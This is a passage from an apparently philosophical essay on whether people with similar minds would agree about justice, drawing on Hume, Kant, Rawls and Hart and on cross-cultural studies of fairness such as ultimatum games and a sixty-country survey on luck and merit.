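Cosmides argued that humans have an evolved device for detecting cheats, which would matter directly to justice. She based this on a puzzle with four cards. In one version, the rule is that a card with an R on one side has a 2 on the other, and the cards show R, J, 2 and 8. When asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule, about 4% of people correctly choose the R and the 8. In another version, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 22-year-old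 and a 16-year-old. In this version, 73% correctly choose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

Buller thinks ordinary logic can explain the difference. The rule about letters makes a claim that might be false, while the rule about beer imposes a duty, and a duty naturally draws attention to people who may be violating it. He also reports that people do just as well with factual rules when these are realistic instead of arbitrary. This is a serious objection to the idea of a special mental device for catching cheats. It weakens the argument from similar minds less, since people who all catch cheats by general reasoning are still alike in that respect.

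Buller's deeper objection is that genes may not specify the brain's specialized structures at all. In his account, genes direct the growth of a surplus of cells and connections, and then activity, mostly from the senses, determines which survive. For example, babies prefer to look at any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and don't prefer real faces to blobs. The adult's skill with faces develops gradually from that crude bias. If much of the mind develops this way, adults will be alike only to the extent that their surroundings were alike. The long-running online notebook *Evolutionary psychology* (1998), discussing a book by the psychologist Gary Marcus, treats plasticity and innateness as largely separate questions. Exercise can change a muscle a good deal, for example, but people don't need exercise to grow muscles.

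### Complexity without genes

However the brain develops, recombination doesn't limit what people learn, because culture doesn't pass from parent to child in random halves. A reply under Yudkowsky's essay concedes that the principle doesn't hold for artifacts or ideas, where people can make many coordinated changes at once. If one person in ten in a town knows a craft with six interdependent steps, an apprentice can learn all six from the same master, and the craft can survive for centuries without becoming universal. Reading also takes years to learn and has many parts that are useless alone. For most of history the great majority of people couldn't read, though they had the same kind of brain as those who could. A legal code or a religion can also reach one population intact and never reach another. These are Bastian's folk ideas, and nothing in the biology requires them to be simpler than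 his elementary ideas.

Tooby and Cosmides answer that learning requires inherited mechanisms. Diet can determine whether a female ant becomes a queen or a worker, but it can't turn her into another species. Similarly, a culture can only produce responses that human beings are capable of. This must be true, but the limits have to be wide enough to allow every society that has ever existed, including caste societies, slave societies and republics.

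Most of the second step of the argument from similar minds survives the objections. But that step made an exception for minor variation, and "minor" is misleading, because a trivial difference in how a mind is built can still make a great difference to how someone lives. If Omar and Ruth both have the ordinary human capacity for anger, how easily each gets angry may decide which of them walks out over an unequal wage. What each counts as an insult will depend partly on what they learned as children. Recombination would not make people uniform in either respect, and they might have to be fairly similar in both before they agreed about what is just.

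## Would people with similar minds agree about justice?

The argument from similar minds requires a capacity that leads different people to approve and disapprove of the same things. A common capacity for anger isn't enough, since Omar and Ruth may get angry about opposite things. Hume thought people did have the required capacity. In the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he contrasts two ways of speaking about a man one dislikes. Someone who calls him "my enemy" or "my rival" expresses a feeling that comes from his own situation, and he doesn't expect his listeners to share it. If he calls the man "vicious", he expects them to agree, so he has to set aside his private quarrel and appeal to a feeling that they have too.

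Hume calls this feeling humanity, meaning a concern for the good of people in general. He thinks greed and ambition can't be the source of morals, however strong they are, because what satisfies one man's ambition does nothing for anyone else's. Humanity may be too weak to make us act, but the same things arouse it in everyone. When nothing else is at stake, it makes us prefer what helps people to what harms them, and Hume thinks people invented words like "virtue" and "vice" to express it.

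If Hume was right, moral words have shared content because people first shared a feeling. This would explain why people so readily condemn a court that knowingly punishes an innocent man. But Hume claims only that humanity determines what we prefer when everything else is equal. Everything else is seldom equal in a dispute about wages, because almost any way of dividing 1,200 euros helps somebody.

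### The Rhine and the Rhone

Hume knew that different nations praise very different things. *A Dialogue*, which he published with the *Enquiry*, begins with a traveler named Palamedes describing a country called Fourli. Its most admired citizen put his own child to death when short of money and helped stab a friend who had once saved his life. Everybody there considers the stabbing his noblest act. The narrator protests that such manners are hardly compatible with human nature. Palamedes then reveals that he has been describing the ancient Athenians, who left unwanted infants to die. The murdered friend was Julius Caesar, and the Athenians put up statues of his killers.

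The narrator answers by describing France as it might look to an Athenian. Frenchmen boast of seducing their friends' wives and fight to the death over a joke. Parents shut several of their children up in convents and monasteries, which he describes as jails, so that another child can inherit everything. Palamedes takes this as proof that morals depend chiefly on fashion, custom and law. The narrator disagrees, and compares differing morals to the Rhine and the Rhone. Both rivers rise in the same mountain, and the same gravity carries one north and the other south because the ground slopes in different directions. He thinks people everywhere praise a quality only because it is useful or agreeable, either to the person who has it or to others.

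Some of his examples are differences that depend on beliefs about facts. The ancients approved of assassinating tyrants, but the narrator thinks they would have changed their minds if someone had shown them how much harm assassination does. Others depend on circumstances. Luxury that would ruin the Swiss encourages industry in France or England, so we shouldn't expect Bern and Paris to have the same laws.

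In the remaining cases, people rank good things differently. According to the narrator, the French give up some marital fidelity for an easier social life between men and women. Both are worth having but hard to combine, so some nations favor one and some the other. More information wouldn't necessarily make those nations agree. People in disputes about wages often rank good things differently too.

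The narrator also makes an exception for what Palamedes calls artificial lives. The Greek philosopher Diogenes tried to need nobody and was proud of it, while the French philosopher Pascal cultivated humility and sought out suffering for its own sake. Their contemporaries admired both. The narrator replies that an experiment that works in air may fail in a vacuum, and that religious or philosophical enthusiasm disturbs the mind's natural principles. This is a large exception, because religions have taught many people what each person is due. It is also hard to imagine a custom that would refute Hume's general principle, since nearly every custom is useful or agreeable to someone. Even if the principle is true, it gives little reason to expect agreement about particular cases.

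### Two kings who wanted Milan

People sometimes disagree because their desires are alike. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant recalls a pledge attributed to Francis I of France, that whatever his brother Charles (the Emperor Charles V) wanted, he wanted too. Both wanted Milan, which gave them more to fight about than if Charles had wanted only Naples.

Kant criticized the idea that the desire for happiness could serve as a moral law just because everyone has it. Each person wants his own happiness, so if everyone acts on that desire, they come into conflict. Hume could accept this, because he had already excluded ambition from the foundations of morals. But Kant wouldn't accept the sentiment of humanity, Hume's own foundation, either. He thought that even if all rational beings took pleasure in the same things, their agreement would be accidental and couldn't oblige anyone.

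Kant's alternative was his categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on rules that could be laws for everyone. Suppose a man is holding money for someone who has died without leaving any record of it. Kant thinks it couldn't be a law that people may keep any deposit nobody can prove, because nobody would then make deposits. By this test, both kings may well be wrong to seize whatever they like, but the test doesn't determine who should have Milan.

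People who want the same thing can still agree on a rule. Two passengers who both want the last seat on a bus may accept that whoever got on first should have it. But self-interest affects which rules people find reasonable. This probably helps explain why Ruth, who packs the most crates, favors pay by the crate, while Omar, who has the largest household, favors pay by need. If they traded lives, each might well make the other's argument. Two people with identical minds could therefore disagree about wages as Ruth and Omar do.

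### The same mind in different surroundings

Evolution may have equipped people to respond differently to different conditions. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, explain cultural variety by evolved mental programs that everyone shares and that process local information. They call differences that arise this way, without anyone teaching them, *evoked culture*. They imagine that aliens replace every human with an identical jukebox that chooses its song by location, date and time. All the jukeboxes in Rio would then play one song and all those in Beijing another, so an observer might think each city had its own musical tradition.

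In another chapter of the same book, they apply the idea to sharing food. Suppose a hunter makes a kill one day in four. If he hunts for himself, he has no meat on 75% of days. If ten such hunters pool their kills, and their luck is independent, they all go without on only 0.75<sup>10</sup> of days, or about 6%. Gathering depends more on effort and less on luck, so pooling gives less protection and lets idle people live off the others. The same mind might therefore think it fair to share meat with the whole band but keep roots for the family. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, do share meat more widely than most of the plant food they gather.

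These opposite rules needn't reflect disagreement. A gatherer who keeps her roots can accept that hunters should share, and both may follow the same principle, roughly that people should pool what depends on luck. Moral realists often explain cultural differences this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of polygamy, which one society may accept and another reject because their conditions differ, though they share a more basic principle.

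This explanation is less helpful when people with different backgrounds have to live under one rule. People judge strangers, move to new places, and keep old attitudes after conditions change. If Omar grew up where a bad season could ruin anyone, and Ruth grew up where income depended mostly on effort, they may have the same mental programs and still disagree about the same 1,200 euros.

### The burdens of judgment

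Ruth and Omar could also disagree even if neither were selfish and they had grown up in similar conditions. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls used the phrase *burdens of judgment* for the sources of disagreement among reasonable people who are reasoning carefully. The evidence may be complicated and conflicting. People may agree about which considerations matter but give them different weights. Their concepts are vague, so they have to use judgment in hard cases. How they weigh evidence and values depends partly on their whole experience of life, which in a modern society differs from person to person. There may also be strong moral reasons on both sides of a question, and no society has room for every value.

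Suppose Ruth and Omar agree that output, effort and need all count. Ruth gives output 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each, while Omar gives need 60% and the other two 20% each. If they average the earlier results for those three formulas according to their weights, they get the following wages in euros:

| | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Ruth's weights | 480 | 460 | 260 |
| By Omar's weights | 320 | 620 | 260 |

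They agree exactly about Lena. Omar's pay was 400 euros based on output alone and 800 based on need alone, so agreeing on what counts has reduced the gap from 400 euros to 160. They would need the same weights to close the rest, and it is hard to see what would guarantee that. Evolution might explain why nobody gives weight to the day of the week a worker was born, but it is unlikely to have fixed the weight of need in a packing workshop at exactly 20%.

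Rawls used the burdens of judgment mainly to explain why free people disagree about religion and about how to live. He hoped they could still agree on a political conception of justice, or at least on a family of similar ones. Jeremy Waldron objected in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that the burdens affect questions of justice just as much. Waldron seems to be right about questions like Omar's pay.

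### Disagreements that facts and reasoning might not end

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias think there is already evidence of moral disagreements that would survive good reasoning. Moral realists hold that moral questions have objective answers, independent of anyone's attitudes, and many expect rational, impartial and well-informed people to mostly agree. In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), Doris and Plakias try to undermine this expectation by finding actual disagreements that ignorance, bias and irrationality can't explain.

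Their main example comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who argued in 1996 that white southerners in the United States have a *culture of honor*, in which a man has to answer an insult with violence or lose his reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, which Doris helped to write, describes Nisbett and Cohen's explanation and evidence. Many early settlers in the South came from herding regions of Britain. Herds, unlike fields, can be stolen, so where there were no police, herders protected their animals by being known for violent revenge. Herding has almost disappeared from the South, but the attitudes seem to have remained.

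White southern men are much more likely than other white American men to be involved in killings that result from arguments, but not in killings during robberies or other felonies. Nisbett and Cohen sent hundreds of employers a letter from an invented job applicant with one conviction. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a vehicle when his family needed money. Judging by the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. In a laboratory study, an accomplice bumped into some male students and insulted them. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85% in insulted southerners and 35% in insulted northerners, and by about 40% in students from both regions who were not insulted.

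Doris and Plakias doubt that bias explains the difference, since being quick to fight hardly serves southerners' economic interests. Southerners and northerners would presumably agree that the applicant had been insulted, so they don't seem to disagree about the facts. There is also no evidence that southerners reason worse.

Several critics question whether Nisbett and Cohen found a moral disagreement. In *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, Fitzpatrick (2014) reports the suggestion that southerners are just more willing to forgive violence. One sympathetic southern employer called the killing "an unfortunate incident", which sounds more like forgiveness than approval. The cortisol levels indicate how upset the students were, not what they thought was right. The surveys are better evidence of moral disagreement, because white southerners were more likely to describe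 violence in response to an affront as "extremely justified".

Two of these critics, Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, prefer a study of Mayan people in the Mexican state of Chiapas. Rural Mayans didn't think causing harm by acting was worse than causing the same harm by failing to act. Mayans in a nearby town did, and so did Western internet users. The two Mayan groups were presumably born with much the same minds, so their surroundings probably explain the difference.

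Doris and Plakias's other example is closer to justice. Researchers told Chinese students and American students of European descent about a town where a murder would lead to deadly ethnic riots unless the authorities punished someone at once. The authorities didn't know who the murderer was, so they framed an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, and the Chinese students tended to say it was right. The two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether riots would cause suffering.

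But the researchers asked whether the authorities did the right thing, not whether the punishment was just. The Chinese students also tended to hold the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment, which suggests they thought something bad had happened to him. Fitzpatrick concludes that both groups may value individual liberty and communal harmony but trade them off differently. On this interpretation, the study illustrates Rawls's burdens of judgment and provides little evidence that the students had different ideas of justice.

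An older case is harder to explain this way. In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt found that Hopi children in the American Southwest tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and that the adults didn't object. The Hopi he interviewed didn't believe that animals are unable to feel pain or are rewarded after death. Brandt concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had different basic attitudes. Michele Moody-Adams replied that a practice gets its meaning from the culture around it, so an outsider can't be sure that he and the Hopi are judging the same thing. If this doubt is serious, it also applies when two cultures appear to agree.

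### Would more reflection help?

Fitzpatrick replies to Doris and Plakias that the people in these studies hadn't reflected enough. Many psychologists think that most moral judgments are fast, automatic reactions that people often can't justify when asked. If people mostly absorb these reactions from those around them, southerners and northerners could easily differ without either group having tried to make its judgments coherent. Fitzpatrick thinks this leaves Doris and Plakias with more work to do, but he doesn't claim to have shown that the disagreements would disappear with more reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral disagreement also says that the evidence from the South isn't enough for a confident conclusion.

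Philosophers have reflected on justice more than most people, but egalitarians and libertarians still disagree about what it requires. Brian Leiter considers disagreement among philosophers the best evidence against moral realism. Derek Parfit had already argued in 1984 that such conclusions were premature, because secular moral philosophy was young and religion had held back moral inquiry much as it once held back science. This may give philosophers a reason to keep trying to agree, but it is not evidence that they will succeed. Hubin's argument that the same desires can be made coherent in several equally good ways is also a reason to doubt that they will.

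Some forms of moral realism don't require people to agree. In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch defends the view that there are irreducibly moral truths, and holds that disagreement does nothing to undermine this view. If he is right, there could be facts about justice that people never agree on. "Justice" would then not be empty, but this wouldn't save the argument from similar minds, because its first step makes possible agreement a condition of justice.

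Other philosophers accept that the differences are deep and try to explain why each side finds its own view attractive. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* treats honor as a system for regulating competitions for prestige. It argues that honor's principles differ radically from liberal ones but are morally plausible in some contexts, and concludes that there is more than one set of genuine moral values. A northerner who reads Homer can usually see why Achilles resents an insult, even if he thinks honor was not worth anywhere near so many deaths. People with similar minds may be able to appreciate the same values without ranking them in the same order.

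Disagreement might also make "justice" empty on some questions but not others. Machery, Kelly and Stich (2005), in *Moral realism and cross-cultural normative diversity*, discuss another set of cross-cultural findings and defend a moderate antirealism that applies only to some moral issues. For example, a person could hold that cheating Omar out of his wages is in fact unjust, but that there is no fact about whether his fair wage is 460 or 620 euros.

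### Rules that any lasting society needs

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that human similarity leads to common rules, without assuming that people have the same moral feelings. He assumed only that people generally want to go on living, and pointed to five obvious facts about them and their world. Given these facts, he argued, the law and morality of any lasting society must include certain rules, which he called the *minimum content of natural law*.

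| Fact | What it makes necessary | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People are easy to injure and kill | Limits on violence | Exceptions, such as duels and executions |
| They are roughly equal in strength | Mutual restraint and compromise | The terms of the compromise |
| Their concern for others is limited | Rules against aggression | How much people must help one another |
| Food and other resources are scarce | Some form of property, and binding promises | Who owns what, and what exchanges are fair |
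| Their foresight and self-control are limited | Some way to enforce the rules | Whom to punish, and how severely |

Rough equality matters because even the strongest person has to sleep, and so can't dominate the others for long without help. Hart thought human beings are somewhere between devils, who couldn't keep rules against harming one another, and angels, who wouldn't need them. Property need not be private, but whoever plants a crop must be able to keep other people off the field until the harvest. Once people divide their work, they have to exchange what they make, and they can't plan exchanges unless promises are binding. Enforcement protects people who would obey the rules anyway from losing out to those who wouldn't.

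This argument avoids most of the difficulties with common feelings. Rivals who want the same thing need limits on violence more than anyone else. The five facts hold for herders, hunters and factory workers. People also don't need to weigh values delicately to see that a group whose members may kill each other at will is unlikely to last. Hart didn't think the rules were logically necessary, and he recognized that creatures who couldn't hurt one another might not need the same ones.

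A society's need for a rule doesn't always give each member a reason to obey it, since a thief can profit from other people's respect for property. But nearly everyone has reason to prefer a rule against violence to no rule at all, so Hart's facts help explain why Gaus expects such rules to be in the eligible set.

Under the minimum, nobody in the workshop may beat Omar or steal his wages, and if the owner has signed a contract to pay him 350 euros, he owes Omar that amount. But the minimum doesn't determine whether 350 euros was a fair offer, or whether the law should let the owner pay so little to a man with a household of four. People could survive under any of the six formulas, at least if every worker gets enough to eat, so the need to survive is no reason to choose one over another.

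Hart also recognized that a society can last without protecting everyone. Slave societies survived for centuries by restraining violence among free people while allowing owners to beat their slaves. The slaves were as easy to injure as their owners and had the same kind of minds, but their owners were organized and armed. Many people would call such a society unjust however long it lasted, so they must be using a standard beyond Hart's minimum. His five facts don't guarantee that everyone shares that standard.

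## How much do people in different societies agree about justice?

Hume took his evidence about other nations from ancient literature and from what he knew of France. Economists, psychologists and anthropologists can now give people in dozens of countries the same choice and compare what they do. The results are easy to misread, because people can agree about justice at one level and disagree at another. They may all have some norm of fairness, meaning that they object to certain ways of dividing things. They may recognize the same considerations as relevant, such as equality, need, merit and rank. They may also give these considerations the same weight. Ruth and Omar, for example, came to agree that output, effort and need all count, and then disagreed only about how much weight to give each.

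### Refusing free money

Economists use the *ultimatum game* to test whether people will give up money to avoid an unfair division. Two people, anonymous to each other, have a sum of money to divide. One, the proposer, offers a share to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible.

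Students play differently. Their most common offer is half, and they refuse an offer of 20% about half the time (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005, *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*). Raising the stakes makes little difference, and some American responders have refused small fractions of $400.

Refusals in the ultimatum game are better evidence of a norm than offers are. A proposer who offers 20%, and expects a refusal half the time, gets only 40% of the money on average. According to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, Western responders almost always accept 40%, so offering 40% leaves the proposer with nearly 60% on average. So even a selfish proposer would make the larger offer. But a responder who refuses 20% gives up money, and all he achieves is that the proposer gets nothing either.

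Nearly all the players had been students, so twelve field researchers took this and similar games to fifteen small-scale societies: three of foragers, six of slash-and-burn farmers, four of nomadic herders and two of settled farmers. No group behaved as if its members cared only about their own money, but the groups differed much more than students in different countries do. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money, among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, to nearly 60% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Machiguenga responders almost never refused an offer, however low, and many seemed to think it was just bad luck not to have been the proposer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where accepting a large gift puts the receiver under an obligation to the giver, some people refused offers of more than half.

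Henrich and colleagues found that two features of a society accounted for much of the variation: how much its members buy and sell in markets, and how much they gain by cooperating in everyday life. A player's own sex, age or wealth didn't consistently predict how they played. Players often seemed to treat the games as something familiar. Orma herders in Kenya, for example, compared a game about contributing to a common fund with *harambee*, the local practice of collecting money for projects such as a school.

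If players understood the same game as different situations, they may have followed different rules without disagreeing about any rule, like the hunter who shares meat and the gatherer who keeps her roots. Describing the game differently can have a similar effect on people from one population. In *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* (2017), Lightner, Barclay and Hagen compared how online players behaved in the ordinary game and in versions presented as a currency exchange or a windfall. So the games are good evidence that people everywhere care about something besides their own gain, but much weaker evidence about whether their standards of fairness differ.

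### Children who turn down sweets

Children have had less time to learn local customs, so their behavior might reveal more about the psychology that people share. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter divided small food treats between two children, and one of them could accept the division or reject it, in which case neither got anything. In some pairs, the unequal divisions gave the deciding child one treat and the other child four. In the rest, they gave the deciding child four and the other child one. Every pair also faced equal divisions for comparison.

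In all seven countries, children came to reject the smaller share more often than an equal one. American and Canadian children did so by the age of 4 to 6, and Mexican children by 10. Children came to reject the *larger* share in only three countries, the United States, Canada and Uganda, and at a later age. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have passed on Western norms, though Blake and colleagues can't rule out other explanations. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) found the Western pattern in Finland, where children aged 5 to 8 preferred throwing something away to keeping more than another child.

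The reaction that appeared everywhere, refusing to get less than someone else, looks the least like a concern for justice. A child who refuses one treat because another child would get four may think the division is unfair, but he may also just not want a rival to come out ahead, or be frustrated at getting less than he could have had. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* notes that people also refuse poor divisions when their choice doesn't affect anyone else's share.

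Refusing the larger share seems a better sign of fairness, but the test is flawed. A child who rejects four treats also deprives the other child of their only treat, so someone who cared about that child might reasonably accept and hand over a treat or two afterwards. Blake and colleagues point out that children in the other four countries may also come to object to unfair advantages when they are older. The study did not include any foragers or herders.

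Some psychologists find signs of fairness much earlier. *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* describes experiments in which 19-month-old infants looked longer when one puppet received two items and the other received none than when each received one. Psychologists usually interpret longer looking as surprise, but an infant can be surprised by an unequal division without thinking anyone did wrong.

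### What ethnographers wrote down

Anthropologists have recorded the moral opinions of many societies that no experimenter has visited. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), by Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, examined these records in 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of behavior: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's possessions. The records indicated a moral judgment in 962 cases, and it was favorable in 961. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people reportedly admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies, using software that counts morally loaded words, and again found most of the seven values in most societies.

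This is good evidence that nobody has found a society whose morality is reversed, so that people generally despise those who return favors. It is less informative about justice, because fair division was among the values that ethnographers mentioned least often, although they may not have asked about it. Hume's complaint about general precepts also applies, since two peoples can both praise a fair division of the catch when one means equal portions and the other means that the chief takes half. Deferring to superiors is also on the list of values, and it could conflict with equal shares.

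### Luck and merit in sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World* (2025), by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, reports the largest experiment on what people count as a fair division (published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, September 2026). As part of its 2018 world survey, the polling company Gallup asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries to choose how to divide money between two workers. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) described the design in an early presentation with the same title. Both workers had done a job online, but one had earned $6 and the other nothing (with the amounts adjusted for local prices). Each participant could leave the payments unchanged, change them to $4.50 and $1.50, or give both workers $3. The choice determined what two real workers received.

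The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The first group was told that a lottery had decided which worker got the $6, and the second that the more productive worker had got it. The third group was also told of a lottery, but half of any money they took from the winner would be lost before it reached the other worker. The researchers measured inequality as the gap between the two payments divided by their total. This was 1 if the participant changed nothing, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for equal pay.

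As Rutar (2026) reports in *The world’s inequality paradox*, participants left an average inequality of 0.366 when it came from a lottery and 0.678 when it came from performance, an increase of 85%. Making redistribution wasteful had a much smaller effect. It increased inequality by 14%, according to Mercer (2026), in *Merit or luck?*

Almås and colleagues distinguish three views about fair inequality:

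| View | A lottery decided | Performance decided | Share of people worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Equalize | Equalize | 27% |
| Meritocratic | Equalize | Leave a gap | 37% |
| Libertarian | Leave a gap | Leave a gap | 37% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Each participant saw only one situation, so we can't tell which view any particular person holds. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) estimated the shares by comparing groups, as they explain in *Attitudes to inequality*. They count people who equalize even after a difference in performance as egalitarians, and people who leave a gap even after a lottery as libertarians. The share of meritocrats is the share of people who accept a gap based on performance minus the share who accept one based on luck.

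Countries differ greatly, mainly over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. An estimated 70% of Canadians and 68% of Australians are meritocrats, while 71% of people in China and 64% in Vietnam are libertarians. Norwegians accepted the least inequality from a lottery. Whether inequality came from luck or performance mattered least in India and China. Richer and more individualistic countries have more meritocrats, which may explain why many Western writers assume that people deserve the results of their work but not of their luck.

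People may have several reasons for leaving a lottery winner with all the money, so most people in China and most people in Canada may agree more than they seem to about which considerations are relevant. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, said in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that people in some cultures don't believe in luck and think that everything happens for a reason. They may not think the winner won by mere chance. Others may think the lottery was fair because both workers had the same chance, so the loser has no complaint. Still others may feel that it isn't their place to take money from a stranger. None of these people is indifferent to fairness, but they differ from the Canadians in their view of the facts, of fair procedures or of who has a right to interfere.

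This makes the libertarian answer easier to recognize as a view about justice, but the disagreement remains. Tungodden and two colleagues also asked adults in Norway and China to decide on rewards for children as young as five. Chinese adults accepted inequality due to luck among five-year-olds almost as readily as among adults, while Norwegians accepted hardly any. Tungodden thinks people's views form very early. Because adults made the decisions, the study is better evidence of how adults treat children than of what children think. Still, children treated so differently as they grow up could easily learn different lessons.

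In *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?* (2026), Preuss, Reyes and colleagues found that about 44% of the business students they tested fitted none of the three views. But Harrs and Sterba (2025) report in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* that the views predict people's politics in the United States and five European countries. Meritocrats' support for redistribution depends strongly on whether they believe success is due to merit. This belief matters less for other people, as we should expect if the three groups care about different things.

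### Need and rank

Participants in the sixty-country experiment knew nothing about what the two workers needed. In a 1984 study, Virginia Murphy-Berman and colleagues asked American and Indian students how a company should divide a bonus between an excellent worker who was well-off and an average worker who was poor. The Americans were more inclined to favor the excellent worker and the Indians the poor one. Their disagreement was very close to Ruth and Omar's, and neither group had anything to gain from the answer.

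In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (2015), Marie Schäfer, Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello compared how children in three societies share rewards for work. Pairs of children collected rewards together, one usually collecting more than the other, and then divided them. German children divided the rewards in proportion to what each had collected. Samburu children, from a herding society in Kenya where elders have great authority, divided them without regard to who had collected more. Haiǁom children in Namibia, whose society lives partly by foraging and values equality, divided them more evenly than the other groups and gave only a little weight to how much each had collected. The researchers concluded that rewarding people in proportion to their work is a custom of some cultures, not a universal human intuition.

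These studies involved few societies and small groups of students or children, so we shouldn't attribute their answers to whole nations. But together with the sixty-country results, they make it doubtful that everyone recognizes merit as relevant to every division. More plausibly, people *can* recognize equality, need, merit and rank as relevant considerations. People in every country Gallup surveyed could choose any of the options, and large countries contain substantial numbers of people with each view. Bechert and Osberg (2026), in *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, also stress that beliefs about fair pay differ within countries as well as between them.

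### How much does it matter that he didn't mean it?

Justice also concerns blame and punishment. Western courts treat a man who takes someone else's bag by mistake very differently from a thief. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues tested how widespread this distinction is in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016). They told stories to 322 people in Los Angeles, a Ukrainian village, and eight small-scale communities of foragers, herders or farmers. In some stories, a character took someone's property, hit someone, poisoned the water supply or broke a food taboo, either on purpose or by accident. In others, the character had an excuse, such as self-defense or insanity.

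People in all ten societies took intentions or excuses into account, but to very different degrees. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and made little difference on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The type of offense also mattered. Some people judged poisoning the water to be as bad as possible even when it was an accident. Barrett reported that one explanation they gave was that a person should not be so careless, a familiar idea to Western lawyers, who would call it negligence.

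In a 2019 study, Rita Anne McNamara and colleagues returned to Yasawa, where people consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking. When the researchers just asked for judgments, Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. After an exercise that got them to think about thoughts, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. They evidently understood intent and could use it in their judgments, but didn't normally give it much weight.

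Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people understand the role of intention perfectly well, even in cases of incest. The study examined a case of the claim, sometimes made by anthropologists, that a whole people ignores intentions. Malagasy people believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, that the disaster can strike innocent people, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. But they see blame and the threat to society as separate issues. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* adds that people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts, so societies may differ mainly in how often they do so.

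*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* describes experiments in five small-scale societies and two large ones. People condemned an offense less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities had approved of it. This might suggest that people think wrongness depends on time and place. Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa disputed that interpretation in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial* (2016), pointing out that people can judge an offense less severely and still think it wrong. For example, someone can be less upset about an ancient massacre than about a recent one and still think the ancient victims suffered an injustice.

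People who give the same considerations the same weight may still disagree about policy because they believe different things about the world. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) describes an argument to this effect by Tungodden and Alexander Cappelen. Two meritocrats will disagree about taxing the rich if one thinks the rich worked for their money and the other thinks they were lucky. Almås and colleagues report that people worldwide believe inequality is due more to luck than to merit. In most countries, the most common opinion is that existing inequality is unfair and that the government should reduce it. People therefore agree more about the actual distribution of income than about the two workers and their $6, though they may condemn that distribution for different reasons.

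### Does every language have a word for it?

A person can divide $6 without using the word "fair", so these experiments largely avoid translation problems. For the same reason, they can't show what people mean by their moral words.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues in *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006) that "fair" has no exact equivalent in any other language, even in Europe. German speakers borrowed *fair* and *Fairness* from English, although they already had *gerecht*, the usual translation of "just". The German translation of Rawls's phrase for his theory, "justice as fairness", uses the borrowed *Fairness*, while the French uses *équité*. Wierzbicka connects "fair" with people doing things together under rules they all accept, as in a game, an idea she thinks is characteristic of modern English-speaking culture. But she holds that all languages have words for "good" and "bad".

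If she is right, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire were arguing about something that many languages have no single word for, and we can't assume that what is true of "fair" is true of "just". But German speakers borrowed "fair" from English, which suggests both that they had no word with quite the same meaning and that they understood the English word well enough to want it.

Psychologists have found similar problems with "moral". In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Emma Buchtel and colleagues compared Western participants' use of "immoral" with Chinese participants' use of its usual translation, *bu daode*. Westerners connected immorality closely with harm. Chinese participants were more likely to use the word for uncivilized behavior, such as spitting in the street, than for exceptionally harmful behavior. Vilius Dranseika, Renatas Berniūnas and Vytis Silius (2018) found that Americans distinguish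 sharply between "immoral" and "uncultured", while the corresponding Chinese words are much closer in meaning. Berniūnas (2020) asked people to list what they associated with *yos surtakhuun*, the Mongolian translation of "morality". The typical answers had more to do with respect and proper conduct than with harm or fairness.

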